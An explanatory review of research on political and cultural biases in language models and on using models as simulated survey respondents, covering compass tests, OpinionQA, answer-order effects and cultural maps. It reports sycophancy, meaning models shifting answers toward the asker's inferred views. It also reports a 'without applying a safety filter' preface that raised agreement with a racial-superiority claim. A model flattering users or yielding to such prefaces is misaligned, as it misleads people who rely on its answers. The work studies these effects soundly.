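# Political and cultural worldviews in generative language models, and how they bias simulated social-science data

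## How a language model comes to answer an opinion question

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them political and moral questions every day. Social scientists do too. Some study the views the model itself expresses, and question it much as a pollster would question a voter. Others use it to simulate survey respondents. They instruct the model to answer as, say, a 52-year-old Republican from Ohio, repeat this for a thousand other profiles, and analyse the answers as if people had given them.

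In both uses, a model's own leanings, if it has any, could bias the answers it gives on behalf of other people. A worldview, for a language model, is a set of political and cultural positions that the model expresses in the same direction across topics, wordings and settings. Whether any model meets this demanding definition is an open question. A default stance is the position a model expresses when nobody has assigned it a persona and the user has not stated any views. A model can have a default stance on immigration without having a worldview, for instance if the stance reverses when someone rewords the question.

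### From the question to one answer

Take the question "Should immigration be reduced?" with four options: (A) reduced a lot, (B) reduced a little, (C) kept as it is, (D) increased. A researcher types in the question and the options and ends the text with the word "Answer:". The program cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights. The network holds no list of opinions to consult. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

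p(i) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j))

Here u(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through a toy vocabulary of four words with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Give those same scores to options A to D, ignore every other token, and the answer probabilities come out at 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. (The numbers are only an illustration and describe no actual model's position on immigration.)

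The program then picks an option. It can always take the most probable one, in which case every run prints A. More commonly, it draws an option at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, so a hundred runs would give something like 44 As, 33 Bs, 15 Cs and 8 Ds. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides all the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of A rises to 0.59 and that of D falls to 0.02. At 0.1, the probability of A is 0.95. At 10, the four options are nearly equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

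The researcher chose the temperature, which determines a good part of the spread in the hundred sampled answers. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the 44 and the 8 correspond to any disagreement among people, though the sample is easy to mistake for a small opinion poll.

Language models produce prose, so researchers need a way to turn their output into a choice among the survey's options. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods. The popular one reads off the probabilities of the first token, adding together tokens that stand for the same option. This fails if the model would have begun with "My answer is", because "My" doesn't indicate any option. Researchers can also block every output except the valid options, ask the model to write a percentage for each option, or let it answer freely and then have it sort its own text into a category.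 The method affects how consistent the answers are. Ahnert and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of the options and by replacing their full wording with letters. For the largest models they tested, answers from first-token probabilities agreed only weakly across these versions (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.74 when they restricted the output to valid options.

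*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to ask a model about a group's opinions. In emulation, the model repeatedly answers as a single participant, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the researcher asks what share of the group would choose each option. "What percentage of Republicans want immigration reduced?" is a factual question about Republicans, and a person who disagrees with all of them could still answer it correctly. A model might therefore estimate a group's views well but simulate its members badly, or the reverse.

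### What training puts into the model

Training sets the weights that determine these probabilities. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. At each position, the training procedure takes the probability p that the network gave to the token that actually came next, computes the penalty −log p, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The result is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author with a large cast of characters, because predicting text well requires keeping track of who is speaking. For example, a model needs some idea of what a retired border guard would write to continue his or her letter to a local newspaper, and it needs a different character to continue a student union's motion on the same subject.

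A base model's answer to the immigration question therefore depends heavily on what kind of document the prompt resembles. A prompt that reads like a talk-radio transcript makes different answers probable than one that reads like a university seminar. Developers do not train the model to reproduce the distribution of opinion among voters. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024) make this point in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, arguing against treating model output as ordinary synthetic data. Statisticians have long generated artificial datasets to protect confidentiality, but they build those generators to match a particular real dataset and can check the match. Language models are trained to predict text, and any resemblance to survey data is a by-product.

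Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train the model further on example instructions with suitable responses. They then show it pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled, usually by a human rater, to show which response is better. They adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of response more probable. Marks and colleagues describe the outcome as refining one of the many characters that the base model can produce, the Assistant, though they say they are unsure how complete this account is.

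Post-training is a second way for political positions to enter a model. A developer might want the Assistant to avoid taking sides on immigration, for example, and raters might prefer responses that sound like their own views, even if no one intends this. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) argue in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that subjective questions have no correct response to steer a model towards, and that any response, including a refusal, encodes an opinion.

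### Persona prompts, simulated respondents and digital twins

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person. In the running example, the researcher adds three lines before the immigration question, telling the model that it is 52 years old, lives in Ohio and votes Republican. The network now computes its scores from a longer text, so the probabilities of A to D change, perhaps by a lot. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting does not change the model's weights. It changes only the context and the activations, which are the temporary values inside the network while it processes that context, so removing the three lines restores the old probabilities.

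A default stance could matter for simulated data because the same weights produce both the Assistant's answer on immigration and a simulated Ohio Republican's. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model given a persona prompt may be doing "second-order simulation", in which the Assistant character plays the Republican and its own habits can show in the answers. They also allow that post-training may make a model's output less varied in general, with no inner character involved.

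A simulated respondent is a set of answers that a model gives under a persona prompt and that researchers treat as one person's survey responses. Researchers often call a group of simulated respondents a silicon sample. To build one, a researcher takes profiles from a census or an existing survey, so that the mix of ages, regions and parties matches the population, and has the model answer for each profile. Algorithmic fidelity is how closely the patterns in these answers follow those in the matching human groups.

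In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) drew 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries, and wrote a persona from each one's recorded attributes. They had two models answer 15 attitude questions for every persona and compared the results with the real person's own answers. They also state an assumption that most users of silicon samples leave unstated, that a simulated respondent behaves like a random draw from all the real people who fit the description. Those people disagree with one another, partly because they differ in ways the description omits. For example, some 52-year-old Republicans in Ohio run farms that depend on migrant labour, and a three-line profile does not reveal which. If the assumption holds, a profile should predict simulated answers about as accurately as it predicts human ones, and simulated answers should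 vary in as many independent ways as human answers do.

A digital twin is a simulated respondent with a much longer profile, built from detailed data about one real person. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) contrasts twins with coarse personas, which rest on a handful of demographic facts and represent a segment of the population. Researchers can later combine twins into any segment, but they cannot break a coarse persona down into individuals. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 people in the United States over four waves, with 500 questions and an average of 2.42 hours per person, so that others could build twins from the answers. For the full profiles in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that lists the old survey questions, each with its options and the person's choice, followed by the new question.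 Other researchers paste in the transcript of a two-hour interview. In each of these cases the twin exists only as text in the prompt, and the same model weights are used for every other respondent.

### Why researchers want them

Surveys have become harder to run. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) cites the usual problems of high costs, long timelines and falling response rates. Kinzinger and Hartmann add that some groups, such as rare demographics and senior decision-makers, are hard to reach whatever the budget.

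Sampling error is largest for small groups. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the standard case in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* If a population splits 60 to 40 on a question, a random sample of 100 people has a typical error of about 4.9 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many interviews. A national poll of 1,000 that includes 50 people from a minority therefore has an error of roughly 7 points for that minority, and getting it below 2.5 points would take about 400 of them. A model can simulate 400 members of the group in minutes. According to Bang and colleagues, people use simulators to pretest questionnaires, to fill in subgroups that a survey has under-sampled, and sometimes to replace the survey altogether. The amount of error that is acceptable varies greatly among these uses. A bad simulated answer in a pretest wastes a little time, but in a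 published estimate of minority opinion, readers can mistake it for a fact about people whom nobody interviewed.

### Four accounts of where the answers come from

If the simulated Ohio Republicans favour more immigration than real ones do, there are several possible explanations, and telling them apart requires looking at the pattern of errors across many topics. The error on topic t, written e(t), is the model's average answer minus the average among the people it is supposed to match, with answers scored so that higher numbers are further left. For a default stance, the comparison can be with the general public.

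Most political audits of language models assume that a model has a stable worldview. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers give the model a fixed questionnaire, score the responses, place the total on an ideological scale, and treat it as a lasting property of the model. The paper calls the assumption "not unreasonable", since political scientists measure ideology in people the same way. If the assumption is right, e(t) should have the same sign across topics such as immigration, taxes and gun control. The lean should persist when questions are reworded, appear in essays as well as multiple-choice answers, and stay the same when a different person asks. Simulated respondents should also err in that direction, whatever their persona, though the default stance needs only to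 influence the persona's answers, not override them.

A model's answers may instead reflect the opinions of a particular human group. Models learn from what particular people wrote and what particular people rated highly, so Santurkar and colleagues ask whose opinions, if anyone's, a model reflects. On this account, e(t) is close to zero on every topic for some group, perhaps young urban graduates. The best test is a topic where the group departs from its usual political side. If the graduates are left-wing on immigration but lukewarm about rent control, the model should be too. If the model were consistently left-wing in a way that no human group is, that would be evidence for a worldview and against this account. In a hopeful version of this account, a model has learned the opinions of many groups, and a persona prompt can elicit those of whichever group the researcher describes. Boelaert,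 Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, describe the dispute between defenders and critics of simulated respondents as one between "representativity" and "social bias".

Accommodation, also called sycophancy, is a shift in a model's answers towards the views it attributes to the person asking, so the answer depends partly on something outside the model. Törnberg and Schimmel note that survey researchers know a similar effect well in people, who adjust their answers to the interviewer. They suggest, plausibly, that the shift comes from post-training, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. If models accommodate the asker, e(t) will move when the researcher keeps the immigration question fixed and changes only what the prompt reveals about the asker. Even a prompt that doesn't describe the asker can contain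 a clue. Few people other than academics and pollsters write bare lists of political statements with lettered options, so the apparent default stance could be an answer fitted to an imagined researcher. A simulated respondent's answers might therefore depend on the asker as well as the persona.

Boelaert and colleagues propose a different account, which they call machine bias. A model's errors are large on each topic and its answers to any one question vary little, but the direction of error changes at random between topics. The simulated Republicans might be too welcoming on immigration, too hawkish on defence, and too far left on pensions. In terms of e(t), the individual values are far from zero but their average over many topics is close to zero, and knowing the error on immigration doesn't help predict the error on pensions. Such errors would follow no ideology, although they could easily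 appear to on any single topic.

A left-of-centre score on one questionnaire is compatible with all four accounts, including machine bias if the questionnaire covers only a few topics. More than one account can also be true. Post-training might give a model a consistent lean on the few issues that raters cared about, while its answers on everything else depend on accidents of its training text. A base model might answer like whichever group the prompt suggests, while the assistant built from it adapts its answers to the person asking.

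## Political questionnaires put to the models

To place a language model on the political spectrum, researchers usually give it a questionnaire written for people. Some use an online quiz with its own scoring system. Others use questions from real opinion polls, so that they can compare the model's answers with those of Democrats, Catholics or pensioners. Both methods place most models left of centre. How reliable that result is depends on whether the model would give the same answers if the options were reordered or a word in the question were changed.

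### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test, an online quiz since 2001, presents 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates, one for economic left to right and one for libertarian to authoritarian (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*).

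The website doesn't publish how much each answer counts towards the scores, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked this out from the scores it returned for 372 questionnaires filled in at random. Eighteen propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. For 31 of the 43, agreement moves the social score in the same direction, so a habit of agreeing or disagreeing can register as a political position. Answering "strongly disagree" to every proposition would give a social score about 4.4 points from the centre, on a scale from −10 to +10. Random answers average out at the exact centre, where a convinced moderate might also land.

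Language models have mostly scored left of centre on this test and others like it. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), Rozado gave eleven political tests to 24 models in 2024, and most of the answers were left of centre. In 2025 Promptfoo put 2,500 political statements to leading models and found that all the models were left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six leaned left. Grok may be an exception. In the role-play scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), it was the only one of eight models without a significant left lean.

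Many such results come from asking the questions in only one way. Debevc and colleagues asked them in 300 ways, varying the language, instructions and preface, as well as the labels and order of the options. They tested eight downloadable models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (the network's numerical weights). For each proposition, they checked the political direction of the model's most probable answer. Random answering would give 50 per cent in each direction, which is exactly what the smallest Gemma produced. The largest Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, gave left-wing answers to 71 per cent of the economic propositions and libertarian answers to 70 per cent of the social ones. For the largest Qwen, the figures were 67 and 69 per cent.

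The bigger models lean left across many variations of the prompt, though about three in ten of their economic answers point right. The lean also persisted when they were told to answer as a centrist. That instruction reduced the largest Gemma's share of "strongly" answers on economic propositions from 61 to 21 per cent, but reduced the share pointing left only from 71 to 64 per cent.

### Comparing a model with groups of voters

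A position on the compass doesn't show how a model compares with voters, because the scoring formula sets the centre of the chart and a given country's public may well sit somewhere else. Santurkar and colleagues avoided this problem by using polls that people had already answered. Their dataset, OpinionQA, combines 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel surveys with the answers of thousands of Americans. The researchers sorted the respondents into 60 overlapping groups by party, religion, income, age and other traits. They put the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and used the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters as its distribution of opinion.

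To compare a model with a group, they needed a distance between two sets of percentages, and it had to respect the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" should count as closer to them than one that answers "not at all". They chose the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. Dividing by the largest possible distance, which is N − 1 steps when there are N options, gives a number between 0 and 1. For ordered options it comes to:

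W = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

F(k) is the share of the model's answers that fall on the first k options, G(k) is the same share for the group, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. (Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out and treat them separately.)

An invented question on gun control has four options, from (A) much stricter laws to (D) much looser laws. A model answers A 90 times in 100 and B the other 10 times. Democrats split 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent across the four options. To match them, 20 of every 100 model answers have to move one step from A to B, 15 two steps to C, and 5 three steps to D. That makes 65 steps per 100 answers, or 0.65 per answer. Dividing by 3, the number of steps from A to D, gives a distance of 0.22. Republicans split 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and matching them takes 190 steps, for a distance of 0.63.

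| Invented respondents | A | B | C | D | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Republicans | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0.42 | 0 |
| One-sided model | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Random model | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The one-sided model scores as Democratic, which correctly describes the direction of its answers. But it almost always chooses A, whereas only half of the Democrats do. It is also further from the Republicans than the Democrats are. A researcher who reports only the nearest group would miss both differences.

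On most questions, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a post-trained model from late 2022, put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time. Santurkar and colleagues calculate alignment scores by subtracting the distance between a model's answers and a group's from 1, then averaging over all questions. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative. OpenAI's base model davinci matched every ideological group better, with scores between 0.77 and 0.79. When Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's most popular answers, text-davinci-003 matched liberals and moderates much better than before. They describe the result as close to a caricature of those groups.

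Each of the 60 groups resembled the US public more closely than any of the nine models did. For most models, the gap was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The post-trained OpenAI models were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-off Americans. The base models were closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, which seems to reflect whose writing is most common on the internet.

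### Order, labels and random answers

The last row of the table suggests a non-political explanation for the base models' results. A model that answers at random is 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.17 from the Republicans, so it scores as Republican. It even seems a better match for Republicans than the one-sided model is for Democrats. This is because random answers are spread evenly, and the Republicans in the example spread their answers more evenly than the Democrats do.

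Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that comparisons of models with human groups often have this explanation. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, about facts such as sex, health insurance, and whether the person has given birth in the past twelve months. Americans' answers to the question about sex divide almost evenly, while nearly everyone answers no to the question about birth. A base model's answers were about equally spread out on both questions.

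Much of the difference between models came from the letters used to label the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the options so that each answer appeared under each letter, and measured how much more often than chance a model picked A. All the models showed a substantial bias, and it was strongest in the small ones. For example, a model might give A 70 per cent of the probability and the other three letters 10 per cent each, whatever the question. It would seem hostile to immigration if "immigration should be reduced a lot" came first, but welcoming if the list were reversed. Averaged over every possible order, each option would get exactly 25 per cent.

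The real base models gave similar results. After averaging over orders, their answers were close to an even spread on nearly every question, at every model size. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but this didn't reliably bring them closer to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest, was nearer to an even spread than to the American population on 19 of the 25 questions.

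A language model has no sex or health insurance, so an even spread of answers may be reasonable on questions about them. The objection would be weak if it rested only on those questions, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same link in the Pew opinion questions: the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to match it. Moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics have the most even answers within their categories. People over 65 and the widowed, whom Santurkar and colleagues had identified as badly represented, have the least even. This link explains the base-model results without reference to who wrote the training text.

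Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift after post-training could also be an artefact of the order of the answer options. This explanation is less plausible for text-davinci-003, whose answers were highly concentrated. Santurkar and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the options reordered and report that their results held.

Newer models still show label and order effects. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports systematic order effects on OpinionQA questions in all three models it covers, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answer of a model with 3.5 billion parameters by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn mild support into mild opposition. *RBCorr* (2026) finds that larger and post-trained models generally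 favour particular labels less than small and base models do, although those tests used reasoning and knowledge questions, not opinion questions. However, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some current models, including ones trained to reason at length before answering, still have extreme preferences for "yes" or "no" regardless of the question.

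These preferences differ from those of human respondents. People tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, but in a 2025 experiment by Braun, which *Benchmarking LLM Competence* summarises, models leaned towards "no" in English. An earlier comparison of nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions found that they generally did not reproduce the response biases known from human surveys. Pollsters' usual corrections may therefore shift results in the wrong direction. Asking each question with the options in several orders and averaging the results does work. For models that return only text, *GYROval* (2026) calls this the only workable remedy, because telling the model that the order is random, or having it reason first, does not remove the bias.

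Debevc and colleagues applied this remedy in their Political Compass experiment by balancing the orders and labels, so their results partly show whether the objection still holds. It applies to the smallest Gemma, whose answers showed no political lean after the balancing. The larger models still leaned left-libertarian, which position or label preferences can't explain. However, the largest of these models has 32 billion parameters and is far weaker than the leading commercial systems of 2026. The newest models in the census experiment were GPT-4 and Llama 3.

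### Forcing a choice and changing the words

Researchers who give a model a multiple-choice question normally need it to pick an option, but in 2024 many models did not. Röttger and colleagues found twelve earlier studies that had used the Political Compass Test on language models, ten of which had added an instruction meant to make the model choose. To see what the instruction does, they put the test's 62 propositions to ten models without it. Three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer. A model from the French company Mistral gave usable answers most often, about three quarters of the time. In a sample of the unusable answers, 95 per cent stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 per cent set out arguments for both sides.

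The researchers then tried four increasingly forceful instructions. In the strongest, they told the model that a researcher would lose their job and a grandmother would die if it didn't choose. The GPT-4 models hardly ever complied, GPT-3.5 mostly did, and the Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering once the threats began. A compass score therefore describes how a model responds to a particular kind of pressure. If a model takes no side by default, the side it picks when forced is weak evidence of a political position.

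Röttger and colleagues next changed single words in the prompt. They tested ten versions on GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model, asking for an "opinion", a "view", "thoughts" and so on. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant but moved around inside it. GPT-3.5 went from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), with the economic score first. For both models, the two most distant points were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when it asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and the Mistral model on 14.

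Röttger and colleagues also asked both models to argue a position in free text, for instance in a blog post. On about a third of the propositions, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format now mostly disagreed, and there were no changes in the other direction. They report that most of the changes on the social axis were towards libertarian positions. This may reflect a general readiness to disagree in free text more than political views, since disagreeing with most of the social propositions counts as libertarian.

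All these runs used a temperature of zero, at which a model always gives its most probable answer. Repeated runs therefore agree perfectly, but Debevc and colleagues show that this agreement overstates how settled the answers are. When they lowered the temperature, answers to the same prompt varied less, but answers to different prompts differed more. If two options are almost equally probable, a trivial change of wording is enough to change which one the model gives.

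One of the less trivial wording changes in their experiment was a preface telling the model to accept the statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In conversation-style runs, this raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a scale with three steps from end to end. It also raised agreement that a one-party state is efficient and that astrology explains things accurately. The three propositions have little in common politically, so the simplest explanation is that the preface made the models more inclined to agree with them.

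Röttger and colleagues conclude that models' answers to the political compass test may be unstable rather than reflect a fixed political position. Their results support this more for single propositions than for overall direction, since neither model ever left its quadrant. All their models date from 2023. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) put 24 political questions to nine models in three wordings each. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters reversed itself on 11 of them, and GPT-5 on one, the dispute over Kashmir. The comparison with Röttger's study is loose, because three wordings give a model fewer chances to contradict itself than ten do, but it still points to a real improvement in consistency. Most of the nine models took a side on almost every question.

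### The issues on which answers hold steady

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) separated models' reliable answers from unreliable ones before asking what worldview they expressed. They used 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites, which help voters find the party closest to their own opinions. The statements came from elections in seven European countries, and the parties had also responded to them. Ceron and colleagues distinguish political bias, a reliable preference on a particular policy, from a political worldview, which also requires consistency across policies.

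Researchers counted a model's answer to a statement only if the statement passed several tests. They drew 30 answers to each prompt and required a clear majority for one side. The model had to give the same answer when they paraphrased the statement or swapped the two response labels, and reverse its answer when they inserted a "not" or replaced a key word with its opposite. Six students answered a sample of the same statements for comparison.

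The best model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, was about as consistent as the students on paraphrases, scoring 0.89 against their 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement. Both did much worse on negations, where perfect reversal would score −1. The students scored −0.69 and the model −0.36. The two smallest models did no better on negations than random answers would. A model that supports both a policy and its negation has no position on that policy, even if its first answer looks left-wing.

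Left-wing and centrist parties tended to agree with the statements on these websites, so a model that agreed with everything would appear left-wing or centrist. Ceron and colleagues therefore analysed agreement and disagreement separately, and found the models closest to left-wing parties on both. The answers of the mid-sized and large models consistently supported an expanded welfare state and a liberal society, and to varying degrees environmental protection. Most of these models also gave answers that favoured law and order, a position more common on the right in Europe, and that gave moderate support to liberal economic policy. The answers showed no clear stance on migration, and only one model showed a clear stance on foreign policy. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models have political biases but no consistent worldview across policy areas.

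Santurkar and colleagues had found a similar patchwork in the American data. They identified the group each model matched best overall, then counted the topics on which it also matched that group best. For text-davinci-003, the figure was 57.5 per cent of topics, averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion. Its answers were closest to those of liberals in general, but to those of conservatives on religion. As they point out, people hold mixed views too, so a mixture of left and right positions doesn't by itself rule out a worldview, although it does rule out a simple left-wing one.

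Alali and colleagues give the most recent evidence on which answers stay the same when the prompt changes, mostly on international questions. They asked each question directly, then with an argument for the opposite side before it, then with arguments for both sides, and then with the framing reversed. For most models, they also translated the questions about particular countries into the local languages. The model's stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, or 55 per cent. The rate varied greatly by issue, as this selection from their results shows.

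| Question | Usual answer when asked directly | Models that never changed (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Are the Palestinians oppressed? | Yes | 9 |
| Was the 2017 blockade of Qatar justified? | No | 9 |
| Should women have equal rights? | Yes | 8 |
| Which side is justified in the war that began in 2022? | Ukraine | 8 |
| Is promoting democracy a good foreign policy? | Yes | 8 |
| Is foreign intervention to protect human rights justified? | Yes | 4 |
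| Is American foreign policy imperialist? | Yes | 2 |
| Did demands for democracy trigger the Arab Spring? | Divided | 1 |
| Which side is justified over Kashmir? | India | 1 |
| Should religion play a role in social life and politics? | No | 0 |

One answer on equal rights for women dominates most of what people write, which may be why the models' answers to that question are so stable. Agreement among people can't fully explain stability, because no model changed its stance on the treatment of the Palestinians, which sharply divides opinion. On the Arab Spring, GPT-5 first answered that democratic aspirations were the main cause, but after a brief counterargument it answered that they were not the main cause. Religion, a topic on which text-davinci-003's answers had aligned with those of conservatives, is the only question on which all nine models changed their stance at least once.

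The figures probably overstate the instability somewhat. Alali and colleagues reversed "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" to "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?" and treated a yes to both as a change of sides. Many people would answer yes to both without contradicting themselves.

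## Cultural and geopolitical values across countries and languages

Countries differ on many matters that political quizzes barely cover, such as how important God is in people's lives or whether most people can be trusted. Researchers compare language models with the publics of many countries by using surveys that use the same questions in each country. The World Values Survey has run in waves since the 1980s, and the European Social Survey has covered Europe since 2002.

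Esin Durmus and colleagues made an early comparison in 2023 using their dataset GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. According to the summary of their result in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), models represented some publics worse than others even when the prompt named the country.

### Placing a model on the cultural map

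Many later studies use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which plots each country as a point. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten measures behind it: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, willingness to sign petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality can be justified, whether abortion can be justified, and indices of post-materialism and autonomy.

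The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. Towards the survival end, more people put security first, describe themselves as unhappy, distrust others, would not sign a petition, and consider homosexuality unjustifiable. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. According to *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), more people towards the traditional end say that God is very important to them, prefer obedience and faith to independence, and consider abortion unjustifiable.

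To compute the points, Nguyen and Ahmad first average each country's answers to each question. They standardise the averages, so that a question with ten options doesn't count for more than a question with two. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten standardised answers that best separates the countries, and another sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. If P₁ and P₂ are the two sums, a country's position is:

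x = 1.81 × P₁ + 0.38

y = 1.61 × P₂ − 0.01

The constants only stretch and shift the chart to match the published one. A model answers the same ten questions, and its answers go through the same calculation. GPT-4o's sums were about 1.8 and 0.1, which put it at (3.66, 0.18), far towards self-expression and close to the average country on the vertical axis.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on this map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. All five resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao and colleagues attributed this to the composition of the training text.

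An older experiment with a base model gives that explanation some support. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which GPT-3, whose training text was more than 93 per cent English, summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. The summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for immigration control. OpenAI had done little post-training at that point, so human raters probably didn't cause these changes. But these are selected cases, and the evidence is the researchers' interpretation of them.

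If training text determines a model's position on the map, models built for other parts of the world should have different positions. Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models, including four from China and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic. All ten models they could place were in the self-expression half, including the three Chinese Qwen models, whose horizontal positions were between 1.81 and 3.38. AceGPT has no position because it refused the question about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the Western result is due more to the questionnaire, which they gave to every model in English, than to the training text. Their data can't separate these two explanations, since Chinese developers presumably also train on a lot of English text.

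The exact coordinates are much less reliable than the half of the map. When Nguyen and Ahmad made the instructions friendlier or more combative, a Mistral model moved by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. They also computed a noise ratio for each model and question:

noise ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's on only two. The denominator measures differences between models, not countries, so if all twelve models gave nearly the same Western answer, small fluctuations would be enough to push the ratio above 1. The result is therefore a strong reason not to rank models by culture, but weaker evidence against the finding that they share a region of the map.

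### Which Europeans the models resemble

A national average hides the disagreements within a country. At Ghent University, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with the 50,116 individual respondents to the latest European Social Survey they had, from 29 European countries and Israel. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers selected 47 questions on values and opinions, asked each one 20 times in English, and took the model's most common answer. For one person and one question, the alignment score is:

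A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person answers 8 and a model answers 5 on a trust question with options from 0 to 10, their score is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. Each person-model pair's overall score is the average over the questions that all ten models answered.

Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09 between them. Within the population as a whole, the widest gap was between Protestants and Muslims, at 0.05. People comfortable on their household income scored 0.04 higher than those who were struggling most. People who were more educated, had white-collar jobs or were interested in politics also matched better, while more religious people matched worse. Women scored 0.01 higher than men. People living on farms or in the countryside scored higher than any other residential group, including city dwellers.

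A person's country explained between 7.3 per cent (for Mistral Large) and 27.8 per cent (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in alignment scores, which measure how closely a person matches a model. For every model, country explained at least about as much as all 15 social characteristics together, which included income, education and religion. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix. The gaps between countries hardly shrank, so the social mix of Bulgaria's population does not fully explain its poor match.

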